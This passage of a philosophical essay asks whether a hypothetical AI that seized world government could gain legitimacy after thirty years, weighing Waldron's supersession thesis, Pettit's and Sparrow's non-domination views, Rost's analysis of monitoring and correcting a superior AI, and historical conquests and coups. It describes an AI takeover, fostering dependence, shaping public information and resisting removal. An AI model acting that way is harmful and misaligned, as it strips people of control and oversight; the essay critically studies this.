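Living under an AI's decisions may not change people's minds much either. According to King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* (2026), Yotam Margalit and Shir Raviv had either a human manager or an algorithmic boss assign tasks to more than 1,500 workers, and asked the workers weeks later about using AI in government decisions. The experience had made little difference to their views, whereas factual information about the technology could shift opinion significantly. Doing a few tasks is very different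 from living under thirty years of government. But if the pattern held, a 90 per cent vote for the AI might reflect what people had heard about it more than how they had fared under it, and the AI could control much of what they heard.

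## The view that time and changed circumstances can cancel a founding wrong

Few people today think the Norman Conquest of 1066 makes the British government illegitimate. Neither consent nor good rule seems to explain this, since the English never voted to approve the conquest and several of the kings who followed ruled badly. The natural explanation is that the conquest happened a long time ago.

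In law, prescription is the acquisition of title through long possession. Edmund Burke applied the idea to politics in *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790), arguing that long use gradually makes even governments that began in violence lawful. David Hume had already described the psychology behind the idea, observing that people grow fond of what they have long had and easily do without what they never had. Immanuel Kant is a more surprising supporter of this view, because he condemned conquest and forced annexation on several grounds. Yet, as Loriaux points out in *Kant on Unjust Taking of Territory and State Legitimacy*, he also recognised that most existing states arose from them, and he does not seem to have thought that this called their legitimacy into question. Part of the reason may be that destroying a state because of its history would return everyone to a lawless condition.

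But it is hard to see why the passing of years should matter in itself. Waldron (2004), in *Settlement, Return, and the Supersession Thesis*, observes that defenders of prescription rely on things that usually come with time: evidence about the original owner disappears, people build their plans around the current arrangement, or the owner's long failure to guard his property shows something about his claim to it. Only people's plans help the AI's case much in year 30. There would be plenty of records of the takeover, and people's failure to challenge a ruler they could not remove shows very little.

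### The waterholes

Waldron's own thesis, which he first set out in 1992, concerns changed circumstances, which can arrive overnight. He imagines several groups on a large plain, each with its own waterhole and enough water for everyone. Group G may keep group F away from its waterhole, because F has one too. Then a drought dries up every waterhole in the east except G's. G did nothing wrong in acquiring it, but G may no longer turn F away and may have to ration the water so that everyone nearby gets enough.

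Now suppose F had already forced its way in before the drought. Its members acted from pure greed, used violence, and refused to let G share F's waterhole in return. That was unjust, and F should have left. Once the drought comes, however, F is entitled to a share of the water, just as it would have been if it had stayed at home. Its use of G's waterhole, which used to be an injustice, is now part of what justice requires. In Waldron's term, the drought has superseded the injustice.

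He thinks nobody can deny this possibility without making property rights completely insensitive to circumstances. If G's right to exclude others depends on there being enough water elsewhere, then whether F's incursion was unjust, and whether it is unjust for F to stay, also depend on that.

Waldron developed the argument with New Zealand in mind. The British Crown acquired 34 million acres of the South Island, more than half the country, from the Ngai Tahu people for just over £14,750, and left them 35,000 acres. A tribunal later found that the Crown had acted unconscionably, and Waldron does not dispute the injustice. But the population is now about twenty times what it was in 1840, most people live in cities, and modern farming produces far more from the land. The millions of New Zealanders of European descent have nowhere to go, since Britain would not take them back. Waldron finds it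 incredible that justice should require the same division of land and power now as it did in 1840.

He thinks the descendants of the dispossessed can properly demand apologies, and perhaps at least symbolic compensation, and he does not conclude that anyone should forget the injustice. He also insists that the original act was wrong, because otherwise there would be nothing to supersede. But he argues that changed circumstances can end the wrong, not merely soften the remedy for it. After the drought, F does G no wrong by drinking, though it may still owe G something for the years before.

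Supersession also gives no excuse in advance. Until the drought, F has to leave. Waldron says that the prospect of an unjust situation becoming just later is "not even the scintilla of a reason" for leaving it alone now. So if the AI could safely have handed back power in year 5, it should have done so, whatever justice requires in year 30. (Whether the thesis would tempt usurpers to hold on and wait is a separate worry.)

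### When people depend on the AI

In year 1 of the AI's rule, most of the people who used to run the power grids, ports and hospitals are still around. By year 30, many have retired or died, and the AI has rebuilt those systems in ways that no human engineer fully understands. Nobody under 30 has lived under another government. If the AI stopped working, hospitals would lose power, food would not arrive, and many people would die. Waldron's argument applies directly to this case, because shutting the AI down might be a terrible wrong in year 30 even if it would have been right in year 1.

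It is less clear that this helps the AI itself. In Waldron's examples, the people who gain from supersession need to stay where they are to live. The AI does not need to rule to survive, since it could give up power and continue as an adviser or a public utility. Waldron treats this sort of difference as important. In 2004, he doubted that circumstances would supersede the injustice of Israeli settlements in the occupied territories, partly because the settlers lived within a day's walk of a state that would take them back. He thought many of them saw themselves as pioneers extending a territory rather than as stranded colonists making the best of a bad situation. An AI with a safe way to step down is more like the pioneers, so its case has to rest entirely on the needs of the people it governs.

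Those needs do not support a right to rule. The drought entitles F to water, but not to decide how much G may drink. Li similarly argues that after an annexation, the settlers' descendants may acquire a right to stay and to share the land's resources, but that this does not settle which state may impose its rule on the population. Patton, in *Historic Injustice and the Possibility of Supersession*, also thinks Waldron has proved only that unjust distributions of property may become just in certain limited circumstances.

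There is also a practical reason to treat land and political power differently. Harrison (2021), in *Supersession, Reparations, and Restitution*, draws on work by Cara Nine to note that returning exclusive use of land might leave its present occupants unable to survive, whereas returning the right to make and enforce laws there would not threaten anyone's survival. That is plausible for most colonies but less so for the AI, because people may need some of its commands to stay alive. Rationing in a famine, for example, works only if people have to comply. But engineers today run power grids under laws that other people make, and an AI could do the same. People's dependence on the AI is therefore a good reason to let it keep running the ports, and perhaps to follow its instructions there, but not to let it write the criminal law.

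Waldron thinks that circumstances can supersede claims to sovereignty. In a 2006 lecture, *Supersession and Sovereignty*, he argued that people now expect governments to perform far more functions than in the nineteenth century, and he resisted returning sovereignty to bodies that could not perform them. A defender of the AI could similarly argue that, after thirty years without famine, people expect a standard of government that no human institution could provide, so the AI's success would rule out returning power to humans.

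Yet Waldron denies that a gap in ability would have justified the colonisers in taking power, so he needs to explain why such a gap justifies keeping power later. The best answer is probably that people have come to rely on the new standard. If so, they need a slow and careful handover rather than permanent rule by the AI.

Another question is who decides which changes matter. Waldron wrote in 1992 that everything depends on which circumstances are morally significant. Christie quotes this remark in *Supersession of Indigenous Understandings of Justice and Morals* and complains that when people in Canada use the idea of supersession, they apply their own standards of significance and give little weight to Indigenous understandings of justice. This could be worse under the AI, because it might have educated most of the people who would judge whether circumstances had changed enough.

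In one version of Waldron's example, the invaders are stranded at G's waterhole, and he says that G has to share with them at least until they can practicably move elsewhere. This suggests, by analogy, that any authority the AI gets from people's dependence on it would last only until they could manage without it. This caretaker authority would bring a duty to train engineers, keep systems simple enough for people to operate, and help human institutions recover. If the AI could do these things but chose not to, it would be prolonging the dependence it relied on to justify its rule.

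### A change that the ruler brought about

A drought is nobody's fault, but people depend on the AI because it took over. Waldron anticipates this objection in the version of his story in which F is stranded. If F's members had stayed at home, they could have walked to working waterholes in the west when their own dried up, but because they invaded, they are now too far away. Waldron is willing to grant that they brought this on themselves and deserve no water. However, many of their infant children would die on the way west. The children are there only because of the invasion, but they did nothing to deserve dying of thirst. So a wrong can produce some of the facts that later change what justice requires.

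He accepts that this has distressing consequences. If an ethnic cleansing succeeds and the expelled population has no real prospect of returning, he thinks justice has to respond to the population that is now there, even though courts should punish the people responsible.

The argument from the children shows that innocent people must not suffer because of how they came to be dependent, but it does not show that the wrongdoer gains anything. Suppose a doctor kidnaps a healthy man and gives him a drug that only she can make, and he will now die if he stops taking it. His need gives him a claim against her, so she must keep supplying the drug, and the police should not arrest her in a way that cuts off the supply. But she has not acquired a right to give him orders. In the same way, people who depend on the AI in year 30 have a claim to its continued services, but their dependence does not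 give the AI a claim to their obedience.

The comparison is unfair to the AI if people became dependent by choice. Perhaps they stopped learning to run ports because the AI ran them better, and nobody prevented them from starting again. They would then have a weaker complaint than if the AI had closed the engineering colleges. After thirty years it might be hard to tell which had happened, since an AI that wanted people to depend on it might only need to be convenient.

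Waldron counts people's attachments, as well as their needs, among the circumstances that can change. The settlers' descendants come to love the land, while the people who lost it have had to build their lives around something else. Similarly, people born under the AI after year 0 might be attached to its rule and not miss the self-government they never had. But an attachment to land helps to give the attached person a claim to keep it. Under the AI, the governed are the ones who are attached, so at most they have a claim to keep a way of life they value. It does not follow that the AI has a right to govern them, let alone neighbours who do not share the attachment.

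In a 2022 article, Murdock makes the more basic objection that the injustice of settler colonialism is continuous. She argues that people who speak of superseded sovereignty treat Indigenous nations as if they belonged to an unrecoverable past. Continuity alone does not refute Waldron, because in his example F was also drinking at G's waterhole the whole time. Waldron replied to Murdock and other critics that the failings of present institutions bear on whether supersession has happened in a given case, but are not an objection to the thesis.

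That reply is fair, but it leaves the AI in a weak position. Food, medicine and electricity have changed enormously since year 0, but the AI's power over people may not have changed at all. If people could not remove the AI in year 1 and still cannot in year 30, and if taking that power from them was the original wrong, then the change in the food supply is irrelevant.

### A founder who does not die

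Waldron turned to the invaders' children because he was willing to concede that the invaders themselves deserved nothing. With most old conquests, that concession doesn't weaken the present inhabitants' claims, because everyone who took part is dead. In the running case, the ruler relying on supersession may be the same one that seized power, and the concession would then apply to it.

If Harrison is right, an AI that no longer has to give up the power it seized may still owe something for seizing it. Harrison distinguishes restitution, which is returning the thing taken, from reparation, which is what a wrongdoer does to make up for the injury. A thief who returns a bicycle after a month has made restitution, but he may also owe the owner a month's bus fares as reparation. Harrison argues that supersession can cancel only restitution. In his version of Waldron's story, groups of space travellers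 crash on a small planet, and one group seizes another's resources. A disaster later leaves the invaders unable to survive without what they took. They need not give it back, but they can pay into a fund, reserve government posts for the group they robbed, or at the very least apologise. Only the invaders can make this reparation, so they still owe it even if a third group makes good the loss.

Waldron has moved some way towards this. In *Supersession*, his 2022 reply, he says that supersession is a matter of degree, though he resists the suggestion that F must always accept less water than G because of how it got there. He also limits supersession to restitution, so the wrongdoer still owes compensation for the original wrong, and he treats each further period of unjust withholding as a new wrong that adds to what the wrongdoer owes. By the same reasoning, even if people's dependence on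 the AI has made it right for the AI to keep some of its powers, it still owes something for the takeover and for every year in which it could safely have given power back.

In year 30, the AI can still compensate many of the people it wronged, since anyone who was 18 at the takeover is now 48. In *Supersession-Proof Reparations*, Lambrecht (2025) reserves the term "historical injustice" for wrongs committed generations ago, by and against people who are now dead, because more recent wrongs do not raise the same philosophical puzzles. By that definition the takeover is not yet a historical injustice. In year 130 all the original victims would be dead, but the takeover would still not qualify if the AI were still running.

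Harrison thinks that only people whom the wrong has injured can claim reparation, so the AI might outlive everyone who has a claim. Lambrecht explains why their descendants would struggle to take over the claim. On the usual account, an event injures you if it leaves you worse off than you would otherwise have been. But a takeover of the whole world changes who meets whom and when they have children, so someone born in year 40 of the AI's rule would almost certainly never have existed without it. This is the philosopher Derek Parfit's nonidentity problem. It is also hard to show that the takeover caused any loss she suffers, since so many later events could have caused the same loss. And if the AI rules well, she may not have suffered a loss at all.

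Lambrecht's solution is to base claims on the wrong itself instead of on any injury that follows from it. He borrows an example from Arthur Ripstein, in which a man enters a stranger's house while she is away, sleeps in her bed, and leaves without her ever finding out. She is no worse off, but he has wronged her. The example fits a benevolent AI better than it fits human conquerors, who usually killed people. But basing claims on the wrong itself raises the question of how a takeover in year 0 could wrong someone born in year 40. That person may not need to answer it, because she can complain that the AI has governed her without authority during her own lifetime.

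A founder that does not die has some precedent in states and monarchies, which outlive the people who act for them. Maori chiefs signed a treaty with the British Crown in 1840, and the Crown still answers their descendants' claims. But the people who run New Zealand today did not take Maori land, which is one reason it would seem harsh to remove them from office for that. The AI has the same defence only if it has changed so much that it is no longer the same agent. If engineers have replaced it several times since year 0, the system in charge in year 30 might be as innocent as the grandchildren of Copp's drug smugglers. But if the AI chose and trained its successors, they look more like officers whom a junta has picked to replace it.

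The founder's survival does make it easier to provide one kind of reparation, a sincere acknowledgment of the wrong. Harrison thinks this is often part of what a wrongdoer owes, because wronging people treats them as less than equals. William the Conqueror can no longer offer it, but the AI could offer it to the people whose governments it overthrew. They would have reason to doubt its sincerity if it kept power that it could safely return. The needs of people who depend on the AI might excuse its keeping power for a time, but less and less as they learned to manage without it.

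## The view that the power to correct and remove the ruler is what counts

On the fourth view, a ruler's legitimacy depends on whether the people under it can contest its decisions, correct them and dismiss it. By year 30, people might be able to run the ports and hospitals without the AI and still have no way to remove it. Its rule would then be illegitimate, however it came to power and however well it has governed.

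### The kindly master

The philosopher Philip Pettit takes this view from the republican tradition, which runs from the defenders of ancient Rome to the American revolutionaries. Republicans in this sense think you are free only if nobody has the power to interfere at will in your basic choices. They call being subject to such power domination, and a slave with an indulgent master is still dominated because he may do as he pleases only as long as the master lets him.

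In *The Control Theory of Legitimacy*, Pettit uses this idea to argue that benefits cannot make a government legitimate. If they could, a well-meaning dictator who gave his country just and efficient laws would be legitimate, a conclusion republican writers thought absurd. Pettit considers the dictator's subjects slaves, though lucky ones.

His best example is from 1766, when the British Parliament gave in to American complaints and repealed the Stamp Act, which taxed the colonists. At the same time, it passed the Declaratory Act, in which it claimed full power to make laws binding them. The new act enraged the colonists despite the repeal, because Parliament still claimed to be their master. A governing AI would be in Parliament's position if it reversed an unpopular decision after protests but kept the power to reimpose it.

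Pettit argues that the subjects of even a truly virtuous ruler depend on that virtue lasting. Such a ruler's goodness would not depend on a passing mood, but virtuous people can still become corrupt or give in to temptation. He dismisses as fantastical the idea of a ruler who cannot lose their virtue. That is fair for human rulers but less clearly so for an AI, since its developers might try to build the virtue in.

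Pettit also considers a robot with no will of its own, designed to do everything citizens might wish. He doubts that it could keep the law up to date as people's interests changed. His stronger objection is that someone has to decide whether to install the robot, and later whether to keep it. If people cannot reopen that decision, later generations live under the will of whoever installed the robot.

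### Why friendliness is not enough

In 1970, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky said that if computers got control, and we were lucky, "they might decide to keep us as pets". Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, answers that the pets of kind owners are still pets. Researchers who try to make a superintelligent AI friendly are working on its motives, but Sparrow thinks the main problem is its power.

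A friendly AI might ask people what they wanted and then do it. Sparrow sees some merit in this, but says that a government's power is compatible with freedom only if citizens can check it when they find the government's reasons unconvincing. Their ultimate check is the ability to overthrow the government, and people who write about superintelligence generally assume that a superintelligence could defeat any such attempt.

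A guarantee that the AI would never want to harm anyone would not satisfy Sparrow, because the AI could still do so if it wanted to. He thinks people would be free only if the AI's design made it impossible for it to want to harm them. He doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence, or that a system with that limit would be a genuine agent. Fixed values would also be risky, because the AI's idea of people's interests might come to differ from their own.

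Sparrow admits that a ruler guaranteed never to turn on people tests the limits of republican intuitions. Taken strictly, his reasoning would also imply that the citizens of every democracy are unfree, because the army could seize power if enough soldiers wanted to. But those soldiers would have to persuade one another, and each could refuse, whereas a single irresistible AI would need only to change its own mind. This difference is one of degree, but it is large enough to support most of what Sparrow says.

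### Control that everyone shares

Pettit thinks some power over people does not dominate them. Suppose you want to stop taking expensive weekend trips, so you give a friend your passport and tell him to return it only with a week's notice. When he refuses to hand it over on a Friday night, he interferes with you, but on terms you set.

A government must answer to millions of people who disagree about the terms. Pettit therefore requires citizens to share equally in controlling it, through a system of influence that is open to all of them and pushes the government in directions they can all accept. Majority rule alone is not enough, because the majority may dominate everyone else. An AI that did whatever 90 per cent of people wanted might still dominate the other 10 per cent.

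Pettit proposes the tough-luck test to tell whether people have enough control. If a planning decision lowers the value of your house, you have enough control if you can regard the loss as bad luck, like a natural accident, rather than having reason to resent it as the act of someone who has you in their power. Under a governing AI that nobody can check, resentment would be reasonable even if an elected council would have made the same decision.

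One step in Pettit's argument does not apply to the running case. He says that citizens have no complaint about the mere existence of the state, because the system of states is a product of history that nobody imposed on them in order to dominate them. But somebody did impose the AI's rule, in year 0. So people would need the power to end its rule altogether, as well as control over how it governs.

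### A government that people belong to

Applbaum, who separates the right to rule from people's belief in it, has a related test. *All Foundings Are Forced* (Applbaum, 2012) starts with the council of Libyan rebels that declared itself the country's only legitimate representative on 5 March 2011. France recognised it five days later. Nobody had elected the council, it had not inherited authority, and it did not control the territory where most Libyans lived. Applbaum argues that a new government cannot get its authority from a proper procedure, because there is no proper procedure for choosing the first procedure. By his count, only two of the 193 United Nations members were independent before 1797 and have since avoided revolution, coup and occupation.

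Applbaum therefore asks how a government relates to people now. He thinks it rules you legitimately only if it realises and protects your freedom over time, and that it can do this only if it is a free group agent and you, as a free person, are one of its members. A group agent is a group that can weigh reasons, decide and act as one, like eight string players who adjust to one another to play an octet. It is free if it does these things competently and no outsider dominates it. He concludes that for adults of sound mind, "the only legitimate governance is collective self-governance".

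Taking your preferences into account does not make you a member. Applbaum imagines neighbours who announce that the majority will choose the colour of every house on the street. They count your vote for blue, but the majority chooses yellow, so they come to paint your house yellow. You become a member only if you consent, if you voluntarily accept the benefits of a fair scheme when you could have refused them, or if membership is necessary for commitments that you made freely and will not give up. An AI that surveyed all of humanity every morning and then made the decisions itself would likewise take people's preferences into account without making them members. It might still have a place in a legitimate government as a representative whom people choose and can replace.

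According to Lefkowitz's *Legitimacy*, a review of Applbaum's 2019 book of the same name, Applbaum thinks that no government is legitimate at its founding, but that it can become legitimate as its institutions develop and more people come to count as members. He even allows outsiders to force a people to be free. In his view, outsiders who depose a tyrant and help his victims build institutions do not violate the victims' self-government, because it does not exist yet.

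A usurping AI might claim to be helping humanity govern itself as a single people, which humanity has never done. As with Buchanan's rule against usurpers, that might excuse the AI's takeover of a dictatorship but not of a democracy such as Norway, and only for as long as the AI was helping people to govern themselves.

### Curing a bad start and losing a good one

If Pettit and Applbaum are right, the AI could become legitimate in year 30, but winning the vote would not be enough. It would have to hand control of its data centres, weapons and money to bodies that it does not appoint. It would also need to hold regular elections and help people maintain a government that could take over. People would also need ways to challenge individual decisions, such as a wrongly refused pension, without having to remove the AI. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) is about perceived legitimacy,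 but it gives a useful account of what this involves, namely accessible challenges, impartial review and effective redress.

The AI would gain the right to rule once these arrangements worked, even if nobody ever used them to remove it. Winning 90 per cent of the vote the day before would not have given it that right, but a much narrower win afterwards might be enough for it to stay.

The same reasoning counts against an AI with a legitimate founding. Suppose every country votes to install a governing AI, under a treaty that lets them dismiss it. Over thirty years, they close the agencies that could replace it, and the engineers who know how to shut it down retire. The AI has broken no rule and the treaty is still in force, but the countries can no longer dismiss the AI. It has lost its right to rule, though it might be hard to say when. Applbaum (2019), in *Legitimacy*, likewise argues that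 even a properly chosen government lacks the right to rule if it fails to protect basic rights, treat its citizens as political equals or act coherently.

At least one AI developer, Anthropic, has adopted similar criteria. In 2026 it published a constitution describing how its AI model, Claude, should think and behave. To help Claude judge whether an attempt to gain or use power is legitimate, the constitution lists three criteria. They are process (whether the methods are fair, such as winning elections, or involve fraud or coercion), accountability (whether the power is subject to real checks and people can later contest or undo it), and transparency (as opposed to concealment). The constitution also calls for extreme caution about giving AIs irrevocable forms of high-stakes power. A usurping AI that made itself removable would meet the accountability criterion but would still have failed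 the process one. The constitution is therefore closer to a mixture of views than to Pettit's, since it counts how power was won as well as whether people can take it back.

### When the checks fail together

In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) asks whether people could keep control of an AI far more capable than any human institution. His case is milder than the running case. The AI has a limited mandate, such as verifying treaties, and at least tries to fulfil it. Human institutions may override it and must periodically renew its authority. Rost tests this arrangement on six dimensions, all of which he treats as necessary.

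| Dimension | What it asks | Rost's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Can citizens assess the reasons for its decisions? | Structural failure that needs new theory |
| Accountability | Can others inspect, question and penalise it? | Failure that technical progress might fix |
| Corrigibility | Can human institutions correct it or shut it down? | Failure that technical progress might fix, though this is contested |
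| Non-domination | Can the governed contest and constrain it in practice? | Structural failure that needs new theory |
| Subsidiarity | Does it act only where lower levels of government cannot? | Structural failure that better design might fix |
| Institutional resilience | Can government carry on if it fails? | Structural failure that better design might fix |

Rost calls a failure structural if it comes from the gap in ability and would persist however people built the system. The subsidiarity problem is that legislatures would keep handing over tasks because the AI did them better. Each handover might be lawful, but together they would leave the lower levels with little to do. Independent reviewers with the power to enforce limits on the AI's mandate might prevent this. The resilience problem is that everything depends on one system. Several AIs that check one another might solve it.

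He thinks the other two structural failures need new theory because existing theories assume that rulers and ruled have roughly similar minds. If the AI's reasoning is beyond human understanding, citizens cannot judge it even with full access. And nobody has worked out what it would mean to contest the decisions of a ruler that far outmatches its challengers.

Rost also argues that normally independent checks would begin to fail together. A central bank that explains itself badly still has to answer to legislators, and politicians can replace its leaders. But inspecting, questioning and penalising a far more capable AI would all depend on people's ability to evaluate what it does. A usurping AI could therefore set up a parliament, a court and an auditor that might all miss the same things.

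Rost's argument concerns an imagined case, and much of it follows from how he defines the gap in ability. Dismissing a ruler may also require less understanding than he suggests. Voters remove governments without understanding monetary policy, and people could switch off an AI without following its reasoning, provided they really controlled the switch. But they would still need reliable information to decide when to switch it off, and the AI might be their main source.

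### A ruler that permits its own removal

An AI that promises to leave if it loses an election may still hold the real power. Rost considers three reasons why a superintelligent AI might accept correction. It might value being correctable, its design might make resistance impossible, or it might lack the ability to resist. In the first case, people can remove the AI only because it lets them, so they still depend on its goodwill, as they would under a kindly master. To redeem its illegitimate origin, then, the AI has to give up power rather than just promise to use it well.

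If the AI could take power back whenever it liked, it cannot permanently give power up. The AIs most able to seize the world might then be unable to make their rule legitimate by letting people correct and remove them. Such an AI might have to replace itself with weaker systems that people could control. Pettit's view that legitimacy comes in degrees helps a little, because an AI that would have to fight a long and open war to regain power dominates people less than one that could simply ignore an election result.

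Making a ruler removable might also be dangerous. Pettit notes that no state dares to give up its power, for fear that others would take over its people and territory. A governing AI might likewise argue that a worse AI would replace it. That may be a good reason for someone to hold power, but it does not explain why people should be unable to choose who holds it. The United States, for example, held elections in 1864 and 1944, during major wars.

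The off switch is a harder problem, because anyone who captured it could topple the government. People could divide control of it among many bodies, but that would also slow lawful removal. In a severe enough emergency, it might be right to leave the AI hard to remove for a while. Sparrow himself allows that there might be circumstances in which we should agree to become an AI's pets. But the AI should not decide when the emergency is over. Rost points out that emergency powers have often expanded and become normal.

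Finally, critics can point to constitutional judges and central bankers, whom voters cannot simply dismiss. In Applbaum's view, as Lefkowitz explains it, citizens need an equal vote on who governs them, but not on every law or policy. Judges may strike down laws that a majority supports if this protects people's freedom and equality. Legislators can also change a central bank's mandate, and occasionally do. These bodies operate within a larger system that citizens control. A country could let an AI set interest rates on the same terms, but the AI in the running case takes the place of that larger system.

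This still leaves open how difficult removal can be before it stops counting. Suppose dismissing the AI took a 75 per cent vote. If 70 per cent wanted it gone, they would have to go on living under it. That might be acceptable for an AI that only sets interest rates, but not for one that makes all the laws.

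## States founded by conquest or coup that did and did not win acceptance

Supporters of each of the four views can cite historical cases. Some conquerors and coup leaders opened up their governments, some brought prosperity, and some just stayed in power for a long time. Many of them won acceptance. History can show whether people came to treat these rulers as having a right to rule, how long that took, and what else had changed by then, but it cannot show that any of them had that right.

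### England after 1066

William, Duke of Normandy, claimed that King Edward the Confessor had promised him the English throne. His army killed King Harold at Hastings in October 1066, and William took the crown at Christmas. When the north rebelled, his soldiers burned its crops and villages, and many people starved. Within twenty years, Normans and their allies held nearly all the large estates.

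The Norman kings provided strong central government. About a century after the conquest, Henry II expanded the royal courts, which applied common rules across the country. But England was already rich and well organised for its time, so it is hard to say how much the conquest contributed to these developments.

The English were slow to accept Norman rule. Around 1180, Henry II's treasurer, Richard FitzNeal, wrote that after the conquest the English used to ambush "the dreaded and hated Normans" and kill them in secluded places (quoted in Spartacus Educational's *Richard FitzNeal*). He added that the two peoples had since intermarried so much that it was hard to tell English from Norman among free people. FitzNeal was a royal official with reason to describe a contented kingdom, and he left out the unfree peasants. But later events also suggest that the two peoples merged. After King John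 lost Normandy in 1204, great landowners had to choose between their English and French estates, and in 1362 a statute changed the language of court pleadings from French to English.

Even so, the grievance came back during the civil wars of the 1640s, when radicals complained of a "Norman Yoke", meaning that William and his successors had robbed the English of their ancient liberties. Gerrard Winstanley, who wanted the poor to share in Parliament's victory over the king, complained of "those oppressive Norman laws whereby he enslaved us" (quoted in Hill, *Gerrard Winstanley*). By then nobody could have expelled the Normans, because nobody knew who they were, so the complaint was about laws and landlords.

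Some radicals thought English law had survived the conquest. *Norman Conquest and the Common Law*, a 1981 article, challenges historians' earlier view that the Levellers, who campaigned for many more men to have the vote, dismissed the whole common law as Norman. According to *Levellers*, a summary of the argument, the Leveller leaders John Lilburne and John Wildman held that William had submitted to the older law. On that view, later kings were bound by rules the conqueror had not made. A governing AI could do something similar in year 1 by accepting the constitutions already in force, though accepting them in full would mean handing back power.

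### South Korea after 1961

Major General Park Chung-hee seized power in May 1961 from an elected government that had been in office for less than a year. His junta dissolved the National Assembly and banned political parties. Under American pressure he left the army and ran for president in October 1963, winning by 46.6 per cent to 45.1 per cent. In 1972 he declared martial law and brought in a constitution that ended direct presidential elections. His government jailed and tortured opponents until his intelligence chief shot and killed him in 1979.

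Under Park, the economy grew by roughly 9 per cent a year. Income per head rose from less than 100 dollars in 1961 to about 1,700 dollars in 1979, at the prices of the time, and exports rose from about 40 million dollars to about 15 billion. Few coups have had results like these. The economist Erik Meyersson counts 232 successful coups in 94 states since 1950, about a quarter of them against democratically elected governments. He finds that coups in autocracies have unclear and sometimes positive effects on growth, but coups against elected governments harm it. No one can know how the economy would have done under the government Park overthrew, which was already preparing a five-year plan.

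The 1963 election suggests that South Koreans were divided about Park Chung-hee. He had controlled the state for two years but won less than half the vote, and such a narrow result is some reason to believe the count was honest. Since his death, South Koreans have regularly ranked him among their most admired presidents. His daughter won the presidency in 2012, although the Constitutional Court removed her from office in 2017.

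But South Koreans did not keep Park's system of government. Another general took over after him, and in 1980 that general's troops killed many protesters in Gwangju. In June 1987, mass demonstrations forced the regime to restore direct presidential elections. Many people therefore admire what Park achieved but do not want to live under a ruler like him. Admiring him now is also safe, because he cannot return to power. Someone who voted yes to the AI in year 30 would be letting it keep governing, which is a much bigger commitment than praising its record.

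### Portugal after 1974

On 25 April 1974, a group of mostly junior officers called the Armed Forces Movement overthrew Portugal's dictatorship, which began with a coup in 1926. Crowds put carnations in the soldiers' rifles, and the only deaths that day came when the political police fired on demonstrators. The officers had no authority to govern, but the government they overthrew was not legitimate either, so they were not usurpers under Buchanan's rule.

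The officers who led the coup in Portugal ended the country's colonial wars in Africa, though so hastily that Angola fell into civil war. They promised a free election within a year and held it on the first anniversary of the coup. Some officers distrusted the political parties and urged people to cast blank ballots, but about 92 per cent of voters turned out, and only about 7 per cent of ballots were blank or spoiled. The elected assembly wrote a constitution, which came into force in 1976.

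Portugal's coup won acceptance the fastest of the five cases, and the evidence is unusually good because voters had just ignored the advice of some of the officers in charge. The anniversary of the coup is now a public holiday. But in 1975 rival groups of officers twice came close to fighting for control of the country, and Portugal became a democracy partly because the moderates defeated the radicals. Even then, a council of officers kept the power to block laws until parliament abolished it in 1982.

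Portugal would be a good precedent for an AI that took over a dictatorship, called an election within a year and then left power. It is not a precedent for the running case, in which the AI stays in power for thirty years before it asks for anyone's consent.

### Hawaii after 1893

In January 1893, a group of businessmen and lawyers, mostly of American and European descent, overthrew Hawaii's Queen Liliʻuokalani. A sympathetic American diplomat had more than 160 marines and sailors land from a warship, and the queen gave way to avoid bloodshed. President Grover Cleveland concluded that the United States had done wrong and asked the new rulers to restore her, but they refused. In 1897, when there were only about 40,000 Native Hawaiians, more than 21,000 people signed petitions against annexation by the United States. The United States annexed the islands the next year.

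American rule brought Hawaii citizenship, access to the American sugar market and eventually prosperity and statehood, with full representation in Congress. For the first half-century, though, a few sugar companies dominated the islands. Even before annexation, the new rulers had made English the language of instruction in schools, and fewer and fewer children grew up speaking Hawaiian.

Hawaii's plantation owners had long been bringing in workers from Asia and elsewhere, and Native Hawaiians now make up about a fifth of the islands' people. A large majority voted for statehood in 1959. In 1993, a century after the overthrow, Congress passed and President Bill Clinton signed a resolution apologising for the American part in it. The resolution acknowledged that Native Hawaiians had never directly relinquished their claims to sovereignty but did not return any land or power to them.

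Whether Hawaii has accepted American rule depends on whom one counts. Most residents have, including many Native Hawaiians, but other Native Hawaiians still seek some form of self-government. Much of that majority descends from people who came because of the plantations and had not lost a government of their own. A vote in year 30 of the AI's rule would raise the same difficulty, because voters born under the AI cannot consent on behalf of the people whose governments it overthrew.

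### The Baltic states after 1940

Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania had been independent for about twenty years when Soviet troops occupied them in June 1940. Within weeks the occupiers staged elections with a single list of candidates, and the new parliaments asked to join the Soviet Union. The Soviet authorities deported tens of thousands of people in 1941 and more than 90,000 in 1949. Armed resistance went on into the 1950s.

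Soviet rule brought industry, and by the 1970s the Baltic republics were among the richest in the Soviet Union. This did not win people over, perhaps because they compared themselves with people in other countries. People in northern Estonia could watch Finnish television and see how Finland had pulled ahead since the war.

In 1970, thirty years after the Soviet Union annexed Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, there was little sign that the annexation would fail. The partisans were dead or in prison, and Soviet elections reported turnout above 99 per cent, with almost every vote for the official candidates. In the late 1980s Mikhail Gorbachev made it much safer to speak openly. In August 1989 about two million people joined hands across the three countries to protest against the pact that led to their annexation. Large majorities voted for independence in early 1991, and all three states were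 free by that September.

Moscow had also encouraged large numbers of Russian speakers to settle in Estonia and Latvia. When those countries became independent again, they treated themselves as the same states that had existed before 1940, and gave automatic citizenship only to people who had been citizens then and to their descendants. Hundreds of thousands of settlers and their children were left without automatic citizenship. Many of them, like the invaders' children at Waldron's waterhole, had been born there and had done nothing wrong.

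### What usually follows a coup

Five cases can't show how common a pattern is. *Coups and Democracy* (Marinov and Goemans, 2014), a study of coups and elections worldwide, found that most successful coups before 1991 led to lasting rule by those who took power, while most since then have led to competitive elections. It attributes the change to international pressure after the Cold War, when Western governments began to make aid depend on elections. The countries that relied most on that aid were the first to hold them.

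Goemans (2014), in *A coup for democracy?*, adds that this pressure changes who attempts a coup. If a coup leader must soon face voters, officers with unpopular policies have less reason to seize power. Coups then become rarer, and the remaining coup leaders hold views closer to the public's. Goemans mentions General Salou Djibo of Niger, who took power in 2010 and held elections, but only after securing immunity for himself and his fellow plotters.

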